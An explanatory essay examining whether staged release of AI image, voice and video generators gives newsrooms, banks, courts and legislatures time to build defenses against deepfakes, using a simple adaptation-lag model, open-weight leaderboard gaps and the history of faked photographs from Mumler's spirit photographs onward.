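# Does gradual deployment give societies time to build defenses against synthetic media?

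## What staged release is supposed to do for the public

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that software has made or substantially altered. Most of this software now uses artificial intelligence to generate pictures, voices or video clips from a typed description. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said.

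Some companies that build generators use staged release, which means making a new system available in steps rather than to everyone at once: a small version of the model before a large one, a few hundred testers before the public, or low-risk uses before risky ones. Developers give several reasons for this. One, the acclimatization rationale, is that if the public meets convincing fakes gradually, viewers, newsrooms, courts and legislatures get time to prepare for the stronger fakes that follow. This preparation is called adaptation, meaning changes outside the AI system (norms, checks, laws, habits) that reduce the harm a given capability does.

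The rationale for staged release raises the questions of whether societies have adapted to fakes and whether a slower rollout made them adapt sooner. People can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to both.

### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems that developers publicized between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

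| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at intervals | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with room to adjust the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
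| Downloadable | The model itself, without some components such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model and all its components | BLOOM |

The staged level differs from the others because it describes how access changes over time, while they each describe a fixed degree of access. A developer can move between almost any of those fixed levels. OpenAI first hosted its image generator DALL·E 2 on its own servers, then offered an API seven months later. It released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, and the model ended up downloadable.

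The more openly a developer releases a model, the harder it is to take back access. A company that hosts its model can monitor what users ask for, limit their requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Users can then remove its filters, and the developer can no longer restrict them. Staged release ends once the parameters are public, even if the developer didn't mean it to. In 2022, Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the parameters afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

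According to Solaiman, developers use the time between release stages to monitor malicious users and study possible harms. There is no standard interval between stages, and serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Solaiman's definition covers work by developers and researchers and does not mention viewers getting used to fakes, although Solaiman does argue that careful release of weaker systems prepares "the broader affected community" for stronger ones. A drawback of restricted access is that, while it lasts, one company decides who may use and study the system.

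### The rationale in its advocates' words

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has argued for acclimatization at length. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes the general case, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company writes that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides themselves, adapt the economy and regulate, "while the stakes are relatively low".

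Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied the argument to video in October 2025. The company had just launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, which it withdrew the following April. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he said that "society and technology have to co-evolve" and that "You can't just drop the thing at the end." He thought it important to "give society a taste of what's coming" because, he said, models that could "deepfake anyone" were coming very soon and video has more emotional pull than text. He cited ChatGPT as a precedent, saying that people had long dismissed talk of AGI but suddenly cared once it came out.

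Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, that OpenAI did not want to be "dropping bombshells on the world" whenever research produced a breakthrough. It wanted people to start "figuring out the rules of the road" before a more distant future in which digital copies of users run errands inside Sora and report back.

Both men were vague about what would count as success. Altman expected "some adjustment", but he did not say which institutions had to adjust, how long the preview had to last, or what OpenAI would do if they didn't adjust.

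People now make the same argument about the pace of AI as a whole. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, so that society's resilience can keep pace. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests. They don't say when these measures were introduced, though how reassuring the comparison is depends on the timing. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he wants capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". These proposals concern how fast AI improves, while staged release concerns the order in which a company opens up a system it has already built, so evidence for one may not apply to the other.

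### Photoshop as precedent

Altman had offered a historical precedent for this rationale two years before Sora 2. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether models that predict public opinion could help someone manipulate voters. Altman said that he was nervous about it, but that people adapt "quite quickly". According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he recalled that images altered with Photoshop fooled people for a while, and that people then "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be Photoshopped". He said AI would be "like that, but on steroids". He also said that companies, regulation and public education would all have to help the public adapt.

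Later in the hearing he told Senator Chris Coons that releasing systems while they are still weak gives people and institutions "time to come to grips with this technology". He said he knew of no other way to reach a very good outcome in the history of comparable technologies. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* has since stated as a general fact that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology".

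These claims are about the past, and anyone with the right dates can check them. Altman describes people learning that a picture *might* be fake. That awareness falls short of discernment, the ability to tell real from fake, because someone can distrust every photograph without being able to tell which ones are fake. Blanket distrust also helps liars. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, passed on a lawyer's remark that defendants had begun to accuse plaintiffs of making up evidence that was in fact legitimate. The advantage such a defendant gains is called the liar's dividend.

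Altman himself worried at the U.S. Senate hearing that as chatbots improve, users will apply less and less of their own "discriminating thought process" to the answers. He was talking about factual errors, but the same could plausibly happen with pictures. The rationale for staged release requires exposure to train viewers, and long exposure to mostly harmless output might make them less careful instead.

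A more basic problem with the Photoshop example is that Photoshop was an ordinary commercial product, and its makers did not ration it to give the public time to adjust. If people adapted quickly, they did so without a staged release, which suggests that people are resilient but does little to show that staging helps. A defender of staged release could answer that high prices, slow computers and the skill the program required had the same effect by accident. That may be true, but testing it would require measuring how fast Photoshop's use spread.

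Social media was a less comforting precedent for the senators. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that it had just approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, a problem that had waited almost two decades for attention. The public had lived with social media all that time, but exposure had not been enough to produce the rules.

### Other reasons for going in steps

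Developers seldom stage releases only to give society time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists three aims for what the company calls iterative deployment: to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put AI's benefits into people's hands. In his own post, *Three Observations*, Altman calls time to co-evolve "one of our reasons" for launching products early and often.

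A staged release can help a company find faults and catch misuse without teaching the public anything. To find faults, the company needs users who will run into them, and the improvements appear in the next version of the product. To catch misuse, it needs logs and the power to close accounts. A newspaper's picture desk gains little from either unless the company publishes what it finds.

Computing power and money also affect how much of a preview the public gets and when it ends. Altman told a16z that OpenAI almost always favours research over products when chips run short, that Sora would get only a fraction of the company's computing power, and that its videos cost so much to make that OpenAI would probably have to charge for each one. He also hoped that Sora would help the company's research and that people would have fun with it. OpenAI gave up Sora as part of a cull of server-intensive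 "side projects", according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, while its rivals xAI and Google continued working on video.

Insiders can disagree about the motive for a staged release. OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputes this, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. A company's later account of why it released a model slowly is therefore weak evidence of its motive at the time.

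Releasing synthetic media tools so that the public can acclimatize to them also causes harm that testing behind closed doors mostly avoids. People can only learn from fakes that reach them, and some of those fakes will do damage. Altman told a16z that he expects "some really bad stuff to happen" and that society will develop guardrails around it. Revell (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* that a year later he argued the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them. If someone loses their savings to a cloned voice in the early months, the lesson mostly benefits other people. The acclimatization rationale holds only if the early harm is smaller than the later harm it prevents.

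### Five dates

"Pretty quickly" needs a unit. Five dates, fixed in the same way for every method of faking, make one case comparable with another:

1. Wide availability: ordinary users can obtain the method and operate it. A laboratory demonstration does not count.
2. First documented deception: someone uses the method to mislead people, and a record of it survives.
3. First written norm: a profession or organization writes down what its members may and may not do.
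4. First routine check: an institution starts inspecting material as a matter of course, without waiting for a suspicion.
5. First binding rule: a law or regulation attaches consequences to misuse.

The adaptation lag is the time between a method becoming widely available and a defense against it being in place. Norms, routine checks and binding rules each need a separate figure, because an average can be misleading. If a profession writes a norm after two years and a legislature passes a law after twenty, the average of eleven years describes neither. The lag is negative when a defense is in place before the method spreads, which is the outcome advocates of staged release hope for. The date of the first deception helps show whether people anticipated the problem or reacted to it.

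Dating each defense by its first appearance somewhat overstates how prepared society was, because that date reflects only the quickest newsroom or legislature and doesn't show whether the defense worked.

### The missing comparison

Suppose a company lets a few thousand testers use a voice cloner one January and opens it to everyone the next. By July of the second year, banks routinely call customers back before moving large sums. The lag between public release and this defense is six months, and the company credits its staged release.

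The banks may need six months after any general release. If so, they would have been ready a year earlier had the company released the cloner to everyone at the start, and staging delayed the release and the defense equally. Or the banks may have planned the new check for that July regardless. In that case, the delay spared customers a year of exposure, but withholding the cloner entirely for that year would have spared them just as much, and nobody learned anything from the preview. Acclimatization occurred only if the preview prompted the banks to act, so that without it they would have finished later than July.

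The same dates fit all three histories. A short lag shows that a society adapted, but not what would have happened under another release plan, because each society goes through its history only once. Two comparisons would settle the matter. Comparing staged release with immediate full release would show whether going slowly reduced harm overall, and comparing it with an equally long period of secrecy would show whether the partial exposure helped.

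An ideal experiment would randomly assign similar countries to staged or immediate release, then record when their defenses arrived and how well they worked. Nobody is likely to run this experiment, and fakes that cross borders would distort its results. A practical substitute is to compare similar systems that reached the public at different speeds, preferably for reasons unrelated to the public's readiness, as with the Stable Diffusion leak. These comparisons can still mislead, because companies may stage the systems that worry them most, and people who encounter a staged generator may already have learned from a competitor's unstaged one.

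Older cases of manipulated photographs can provide a baseline for how long norms, checks and laws take to form when no developer manages the pace. Comparisons between AI releases address the question most directly, but there are few releases to compare, and they overlap in time. Experiments on viewers can establish cause by assigning exposure at random, but they measure effects on individuals over minutes or weeks, not how legislatures respond over years. Audits test whether labels and detection software stop fakes. Without that evidence, knowing that a defense was adopted early is of little use.

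## When a delay would help, in theory

When a company delays releasing a generator, the delay protects the public only if someone uses the time to build a defense. Whether it helps therefore depends on what prompts people to start that work, how long they take, and whether a competitor releases an equally good generator before they finish.

### From a video generator to a lost election

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. For example, a company trains a video generator that can copy a face from photographs (development), then opens it to the public (diffusion). Two days before a mayoral election, someone makes a fake clip of a candidate taking a bribe (use). Voters believe the clip (initial harm), and the candidate loses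 an election she would have won (impact).

Staged release acts on diffusion, while adaptation acts on the later steps. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. Avoidance makes a fake clip less likely to appear, as when a legislature makes election fakes a crime or a social media platform requires proof that a person is opening each new account. Defense makes the clip less likely to fool anyone, as when a newspaper asks for the original recording before it runs the story. Remedy limits the damage once voters have been fooled. An independent inquiry can establish what happened, and in extreme cases a government can rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for reasons other than deepfakes.

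Societies have fewer defenses against some fakes. A sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake, so teaching viewers to spot fakes does little for the victim. The remaining defenses are avoidance and remedy, which mostly need laws and cooperative platforms.

To put any of these measures in place, a society has to identify and assess the risk, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to go through this cycle resilience. In the mayor's case, an election commission would learn that ordinary people can now make such clips. It might compare a hotline for newsrooms with a contract for detection software, choose the hotline, and test it with a planted clip before the campaign. A commission with technical staff and the editors' phone numbers might do this in weeks,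 while one without them might not start until after the election.

Previewing a generator can help identify the risk, because early information makes forecasts of harm more accurate. The paper recommends staged release partly for this reason and partly because it gives society "more time to implement adaptations". But the paper offers a framework and doesn't test whether societies use the time. One of its examples is discouraging, because governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

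### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's appearance in the most advanced AI systems and its wide availability. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was writing about AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons, but the reasoning applies to any ability that gets cheaper.

Building the best model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of performance costs less. According to Bernardi and colleagues, training OpenAI's text model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research findings, reports that a consumer graphics chip can match frontier performance after a year or less. Making a convincing clip of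 a mayor requires a fixed level of performance, so anyone trying to keep that ability scarce has to restrict more people every year. This is why Toner prefers to treat the scarcity as temporary and prepare for its end.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability by a limited amount, or forecasters can predict the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. The buffer can begin as soon as people have a clear forecast, even before the finished system exists.

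Even a longer buffer may be too short. Officials may have to deal with several threats at once, and some defenses are hard to install. A new technique may also suddenly strengthen models that are already in circulation. Something like this happened with images in 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how DreamBooth, a tool for adapting image generators, appeared a month after the open release of Stable Diffusion. It let users teach the generator a particular person's face from three to five photographs. Early abuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but now almost anyone with a few pictures online could become a target.

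### Counting the unprotected months

A small calculation shows what a delay can buy. All its numbers are invented. Count the months from the day a company first shows a new voice cloner in public. That cloner, or an equally good one, becomes widely available after C months. A bank starts work on a defense after S months and needs D months to finish it. Its customers face cloned voices without a working defense from month C until month S + D, so:

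unprotected months = S + D − C, or zero if that is negative

If the bank starts work 6 months after the first showing and needs 24 months to finish, and the cloner spreads 9 months after the showing, customers go unprotected for 6 + 24 − 9 = 21 months. Delaying the release by six months would cut this to 15 months, and delaying it by 21 months would close the gap. The bank could also shorten the gap by six months by starting on the day of the first showing or by finishing the work in 18 months.

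All of this assumes that the bank starts work at the first showing. Suppose it instead starts r months after the cloner comes into general use. It then finishes in month C + r + D, which leaves customers unprotected for r + D months. With r = 3, that is 27 months, whether the company delays for a week or for five years.

The formula treats the defense as useless until the bank finishes it, although a partly built defense may stop some fraud. It also counts every month as equally harmful. If fakes multiply and improve, a month without protection may do more harm later than it would now. The formula also leaves out the harm done during a preview and the loss to people who have to wait to use the cloner for good purposes.

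### Time, exposure or losses

The trigger for building defenses therefore matters as much as the time it takes to build them. Institutions that know what is coming may use the time to plan, budget and act, even if they have not encountered any fakes. They may instead need exposure to weak fakes to learn how to handle strong ones. Or they may respond to losses and incentives, doing little until fakes lose them money or votes, or lead to a lawsuit.

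These explanations predict different results for the same release. Suppose a company can release a generator in one of three ways. It can open the system to everyone on the day it first shows it, show samples that day but withhold the system for a year, or give limited access for a year and let the results circulate. Building the defense takes 24 months in every case. That work starts 6 months after the first showing if time drives it, 6 months after fakes from the system begin to circulate if exposure drives it, and 3 months after general release if losses drive it. The table shows the number of unprotected months in each case.

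| What drives the work | Open at once | Samples only for a year | Limited access for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Exposure | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Losses | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The numbers are again invented, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful. If time drives adaptation, an announcement works as well as a preview, but complete secrecy would waste the delay because nobody would know to start adapting. The acclimatization rationale depends on the exposure row, the only one in which limited access does better than samples. If losses drive adaptation, neither plan helps.

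The explanations also predict different patterns in the historical record. If defenses depend on time, institutions that got the same warning should finish building them at about the same date, even where few fakes circulated. If they depend on exposure, the places that met the most weak fakes should be ready first. If they depend on losses, a bank that has to refund defrauded customers should act before a platform that earns advertising money from the same fakes, and new rules should follow scandals more closely than product launches. A law that makes platforms pay for the damage should then also speed up their defenses, even if no developer changes its release plans.

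In practice the causes can mix. Suppose someone uses limited access to commit a fraud in month 4, and the bank reacts three months later. It finishes its defenses in month 31, so its customers go unprotected for 19 months after general release instead of 27. The preview shortens that period only because somebody loses money during it, which prompts the bank to act.

### When practice on weak fakes carries over

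Practice on early fakes helps against later ones when the defense works however convincing the fake is. An accountant who has learned to hang up and call the director back on a known number is just as safe when the cloned voice becomes perfect. The same is true of journalists who check who filmed a clip and where. But learning to look for hands with six fingers stops helping viewers once the software draws hands correctly.

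Stronger systems can also change who gets faked and how often. Experience with fakes of celebrities does not prepare a school for fake pictures of its pupils. A newsroom that can check ten clips a day by telephone will not keep up when a thousand arrive, even though its method is sound.

Forgers also adapt to defenses. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) describes a hypothetical world in which international bodies require watermarks, signals embedded in content to mark it as AI-made. Attackers respond with software that removes watermarks from fakes and adds forged ones to genuine pictures, making those pictures look fake. The scenario is speculative and doesn't show how often this happens, and the paper acknowledges that such contests can also leave defenders stronger.

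If defensive work doesn't carry over from one generation of fakes to the next, defenders may never catch up. This happens, for example, when each generation needs a new defense that takes 24 months to build and a new generation arrives every 12 months. Delaying every generation by six months would move the whole sequence back but leave defenders just as far behind.

### How long before a rival ends the delay

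A company controls its own release date, but C depends on when any equally good system first becomes widely available. In the bank example, a six-month delay moved wide availability from month 9 to month 15. If a rival publishes an equivalent open-weight model in month 10, the delay gains one month instead of six.

Blind comparisons give a rough idea of how soon that happens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people two outputs from the same request without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time. The figures below for images and voices come from the firm's *Text to Image Leaderboard* and *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, and the video ratings come from Arena (2026), a site that ranks models in a similar way.

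| Medium | Best open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Qwen-Image-2.1 (September 2026) | Nano Banana Pro (November 2025) | 10 months |
| Voices | Fish Audio S2 Pro (March 2026) | Speech 2.6 HD (October 2025) | 5 months |
| Video | MiniMax H3 (July 2026) | Seedance 2.0 (March 2026) | 4 months |

These matches are approximate. Nano Banana Pro rates 65 points above Qwen-Image-2.1. An earlier closed model, Seedream 4.0 from September 2025, matches Qwen-Image-2.1 within the margin of error, and by that comparison the gap for images is a year. Given the margins for voices, that gap could also be longer than five months. MiniMax H3 still scores slightly below Seedance 2.0 on Arena, by 24 points.

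With the bank's invented 6 and 24 months and the gaps in the table, the formula gives 20 unprotected months for images, 25 for voices and 26 for video. These figures would be the same even if the makers of the closed models never released them, so the open-weight gap limits how much one company's caution can achieve.

The ratings measure what people like, though, not how useful a model is for forgery. The voice ranking compares each company's ready-made voices, not copies of real people. A mediocre clone may be good enough for fraud over a bad telephone line. If so, the buffer ended long ago, however far ahead the best closed model is. An open-weight model without filters may also be more useful to a forger than a better closed one that refuses to imitate real people.

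The measured gap between open and closed language models depends heavily on the test. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026 and later put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

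It is also unclear whether open models are catching up faster. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that they take half as long to catch up in each new generation. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

For video, the average would have been a poor guide. Around June 2026, the best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was 235 points behind the leader, so viewers would have preferred the leader about four times in five. MiniMax H3 closed most of that gap in July. In November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* listed H3 at 1159, Pika H3 Flex at 1124, and the next open-weight model at 939. So one or two developers ended the buffer for everyone, and an institution that planned around June's ranking would have expected more time than it got.

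Restraint by the leading companies can still reduce abuse after an open release. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of OpenAI's guarded DALL·E 2 to make sexual pictures of particular people. That abuse developed around Stable Diffusion, whose filter anyone could switch off. In October 2025 they searched CivitAI, a site where people share models and their output, for videos made with popular open-weight systems. The Wan 2.x family accounted for 94% of the hits for sexual videos and 91% of the hits for other videos, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its popularity. Still, when so few systems supply so many users, their developers and distributors can make abuse harder by filtering training data or removing versions specialized for it. Determined experts would get around this, but many other people would not bother, so fewer fakes would be made each month before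 defenses were in place, even if that period were no shorter.

### Idle months and direct investment

A delay can go unused even if no rival cuts it short. Bernardi and colleagues say people fail to act on remedies they know about because too few of them share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Waiting does not fix these problems, and deadlines can make them worse. If a bank needs 24 months to build a defense and always starts three months before the expected release, its customers are unprotected for 24 − 3 = 21 months after release, however long the delay. Toner concedes that a buffer is worth little without several large projects pursued with urgency.

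In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), conclude that governments should invest in resilience directly, because better-prepared institutions help wherever the threat comes from. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's unpredictable new risks justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They reply that restrictions depend on a single chokepoint and can provide only a few months' delay, because open-weight models are so close behind. If someone then finds a cheaper way to train models, a society that relied on the restrictions has nothing else to protect it.

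The formula supports them on one important point, the value of building defenses faster. If losses drive adaptation, a delay doesn't shorten the unprotected period, but halving the time needed to build defenses from 24 months to 12 cuts it from 27 months to 15. Money for shared fraud databases or a newsroom's verification desk could shorten that period under any of the three explanations.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their historical evidence from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, people responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and payments for reporting flaws, and did not restrict access to computers. Software that finds flaws automatically was free to everyone, and it helped defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

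The comparison with computer worms is weaker for fakes in two ways. A software company can repair millions of machines with one update, but no single update can teach millions of viewers to recognize fakes. And a tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, whereas a video generator is much less useful to a newspaper trying to identify fakes. At best, it supplies examples for training a detector.

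Governments may also fail to make the investment. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a handful of companies alone. That makes a delay attractive to a government that struggles with ordinary policymaking, but such a government is also the least likely to use the time well.

Few people on either side want only delays or only investment in defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-run testing before release could give defenders more time, and Toner wants modest delays as well as large investments. How much a delay of a few months helps depends on how long a defense takes to build. If a new voice cloner is held back for five months, a bank that starts at once and needs four months to introduce callbacks would have them in place before the release. A legislature that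 starts the same day and needs 24 months to pass a law would still leave the bank's customers without one for 19 months after the release.

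## Faked photographs in newspapers and courts since the 1860s

Faked photographs spread slowly, even though no developer planned how photography would reach the public, because making one required a camera, a darkroom and training. For decades, few people outside the trade had all three. The nineteenth century can therefore serve as a baseline for how newspapers and courts respond to fakes that spread slowly.

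### How photographers altered pictures

Early plates were so sensitive to blue light that a photographer who exposed the land correctly often overexposed the sky. Many photographers therefore printed the land from one negative and the sky from another on the same sheet. The French photographer Gustave Le Gray used the same clouds in several seascapes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends*. Others cut people out of separate portraits, pasted them together and photographed the collage. George Washington Wilson assembled a crowd of society figures this way in 1857, and his gallerist received many inquiries about when and where they had met.

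Multiple exposure puts two images on one sheet, one after the other. If the second gets less light than usual, it comes out translucent. In hand retouching, an artist paints or draws on the negative or the print. Portrait studios offered this as a service, which could give clients fewer wrinkles or a smaller nose in their portraits.

By the 1850s photographers were exhibiting retouched pictures, sometimes beside the originals, as the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote recounts in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023). Photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep such pictures out of their exhibitions, an early attempt at a norm that did not bind portrait studios or newspapers.

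### Ghosts and massacres

In 1862 William Mumler, a Boston photographer, began selling portraits in which a pale, ghostly figure stood near the sitter. Many customers recognized the figure as a dead relative. Other photographers suspected double exposure, but a few who followed Mumler into the darkroom could not work out how he did it.

Seven years later a reporter complained to New York's City Hall, and the city marshal charged Mumler with fraud. The showman P. T. Barnum testified against him and produced a spirit photograph of himself that he had staged to show how easy the trick was. Barnum's picture showed that someone could fake a ghost, but not that Mumler had done so. After more than a month the judge let Mumler go because the prosecution had not proved "trick and deception".

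Fraud law, the legal defense against faked spirit photographs, existed long before the photographs did. It failed in Mumler's case because nobody could establish how he had made his pictures.

The hearing set off a small panic. In May 1869, a columnist in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Habgood-Coote compares the passage with recent predictions about deepfakes. The columnist worried about private reputations and about future historians, and wrote that people had treasured photographs in the belief that they could not lie. Peter Manseau, a historian who wrote a book on the trial, doubts that this belief was widespread. He told Smithsonian magazine that at the time there was "no understanding that an image should be objective". If Manseau is right, the later norms against faking mostly created trust in photographs rather than restoring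 it.

After the trial, Mumler kept working and made his best-known picture, which shows Mary Todd Lincoln with her murdered husband's ghost. People may still have learned something from the publicity. Manseau thinks many customers took the pictures seriously but not literally, and wanted comfort more than proof.

The Paris photographer Eugène Appert faked photographs for a political purpose. The Paris Commune, a revolutionary government, held the city in the spring of 1871. After its defeat that year, Appert produced a series called *Les Crimes de la Commune*, which showed the Communards shooting prisoners and jailing women and priests. He photographed the real streets, then actors in the poses he wanted, replaced the actors' heads with those of Communards and painted over the joins. Some of the heads came from portraits he had taken of the Communards in prison. He labeled the pictures with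 dates and names, and they sold widely as prints and postcards.

Accounts differ on whether buyers believed the montages were real. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) states that the series seems to have convinced a large part of the French public. Habgood-Coote finds the evidence unclear but thinks it likely that people who knew nothing of photographic tricks took the pictures seriously. As late as the 1930s, even a historian took the montages for real photographs of staged scenes.

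### "Everybody fakes"

Until the 1880s newspapers could not print photographs directly. Engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Halftone printing, which breaks a picture into tiny dots of ink, removed the need for an engraver, but printers kept the habit of improving pictures. Stephen Horgan, an engraver, wrote in 1884 that "all photographs are altered to a greater or lesser degree" before they appear in a newspaper. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'." Film-makers covering the Spanish-American War that year staged cavalry charges, and sea battles with toy boats.

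Few in the trade thought faking photographs was shameful. As late as 1902, a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking", and argued that it could reach a higher truth than mere realism.

Andie Tucher, a historian of journalism, has traced how "fake" became an insult. In the 1880s reporters commonly invented details to enliven a story, and "fake" was a neutral name for the technique. By the late 1890s reporters had begun to see themselves as professionals who dealt in facts, and they used "fake" to condemn colleagues who did not. News photographers then followed their example. They pointed out that a camera records mechanically, publicly committed themselves to the truth, and called photographers who manipulated their pictures fakers.

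Habgood-Coote uses this history to answer the philosopher Regina Rini. Rini argues that video lets people check what others tell them, because viewers can learn from a recording without trusting whoever made it, and that deepfakes would destroy this independence. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers never had it. They rely on the people who took, processed and published a news photograph, just as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintain it. The photograph deserves trust as long as most of those people follow good norms. On this view, a deepfake is one more breach of those norms, and such breaches weaken trust in recordings without making them worthless. Habgood-Coote concludes that changes in how people made and received pictures did as much to deal with manipulation as changes in technology.

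The new norm did not stop all newspapers from faking photographs. Although "fake" had been a term of abuse among journalists for about thirty years, the *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid, illustrated the news in the 1920s and 1930s with "composographs", made by posing actors on a set and pasting in the faces of the people in the story. One from January 1927 depicted the scandal around a couple the papers called Peaches and "Daddy" Browning. Many composographs sexualized the women in them, and Habgood-Coote considers them a forerunner of pornographic deepfakes.

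### Time, exposure or the need for credibility

Three things could trigger defenses: time, exposure, and losses or incentives. Time explains little here, since newspapers were still routinely altering pictures three decades after the *World* printed its warning in 1869. Different groups also drew different conclusions from the same warning. In 1903, while news photographers were turning against manipulation, the art photographer Edward Steichen argued that every photograph is "a fake from start to finish" and that nobody should expect otherwise.

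Exposure to faked pictures is a slightly better explanation for the norm against altering photographs. A reader who doesn't know that pictures can lie has no reason to prefer a photographer who promises not to alter them, so the norm probably needed an audience that had heard of faking, and that audience grew. In 1920 two girls in Cottingley, England, fooled Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, with photographs of fairies. When he defended the pictures in print, a 1922 headline about him read "Hopelessly Crazy?" But newspaper readers had seen altered pictures for decades before the profession objected, so exposure alone was not enough.

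The need for credibility fits the pattern best. Reporters and news photographers sold facts, so they gained from a reputation for not inventing them. Art photographers, who sold beauty, and the *Graphic*, which sold scandal, lost little by faking. The same reasoning applies to propaganda, which Habgood-Coote lists among the uses of manipulation that survived after the 1930s. A government that controls the press has no competitor to expose its fakes. After Stalin had his former police chief Nikolai Yezhov shot in 1940, Soviet retouchers removed Yezhov from a photograph of the two men side by side.

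This explanation relies heavily on Tucher's interpretation of one profession in one country. Better cameras and film may also have reduced the need for retouching over the same years, and the two causes are now hard to separate. Still, halftone printing, the technology that mattered most to newspapers, was in use by the 1880s, and faking continued after that.

The norm among news photographers covered only their own pictures, so it did little against fakes from outside the profession. In 1933 Betty Archer sold a London publisher a book of aerial combat photographs that her husband had supposedly taken in the First World War. According to Smithsonian magazine, archivists discovered only in 1984 that he had staged the scenes with model planes. The most famous picture of the Loch Ness monster dates from 1934, and it was 41 years before the son of one of the hoaxers admitted that it showed a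 toy. Catching such fakes would have required routine checks, and nobody checked either of these effectively for decades.

### How courts came to accept photographs

Judges could not rely on professional pride to prevent faked photographs, because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to cheat. According to the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, American courts in the later nineteenth century dealt with this problem by treating a photograph like a map or a diagram. A lawyer could show it to the jury if a witness who knew the scene testified that it was accurate. The testimony was the evidence, and the photograph illustrated it. The witness was supposed to notice any alterations.

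That method fails when nobody saw the event. For example, film from an automatic camera in a bank may be the only record of a robbery. Courts later came to accept such pictures without a witness to vouch for them, on proof that the camera and the processing worked properly.

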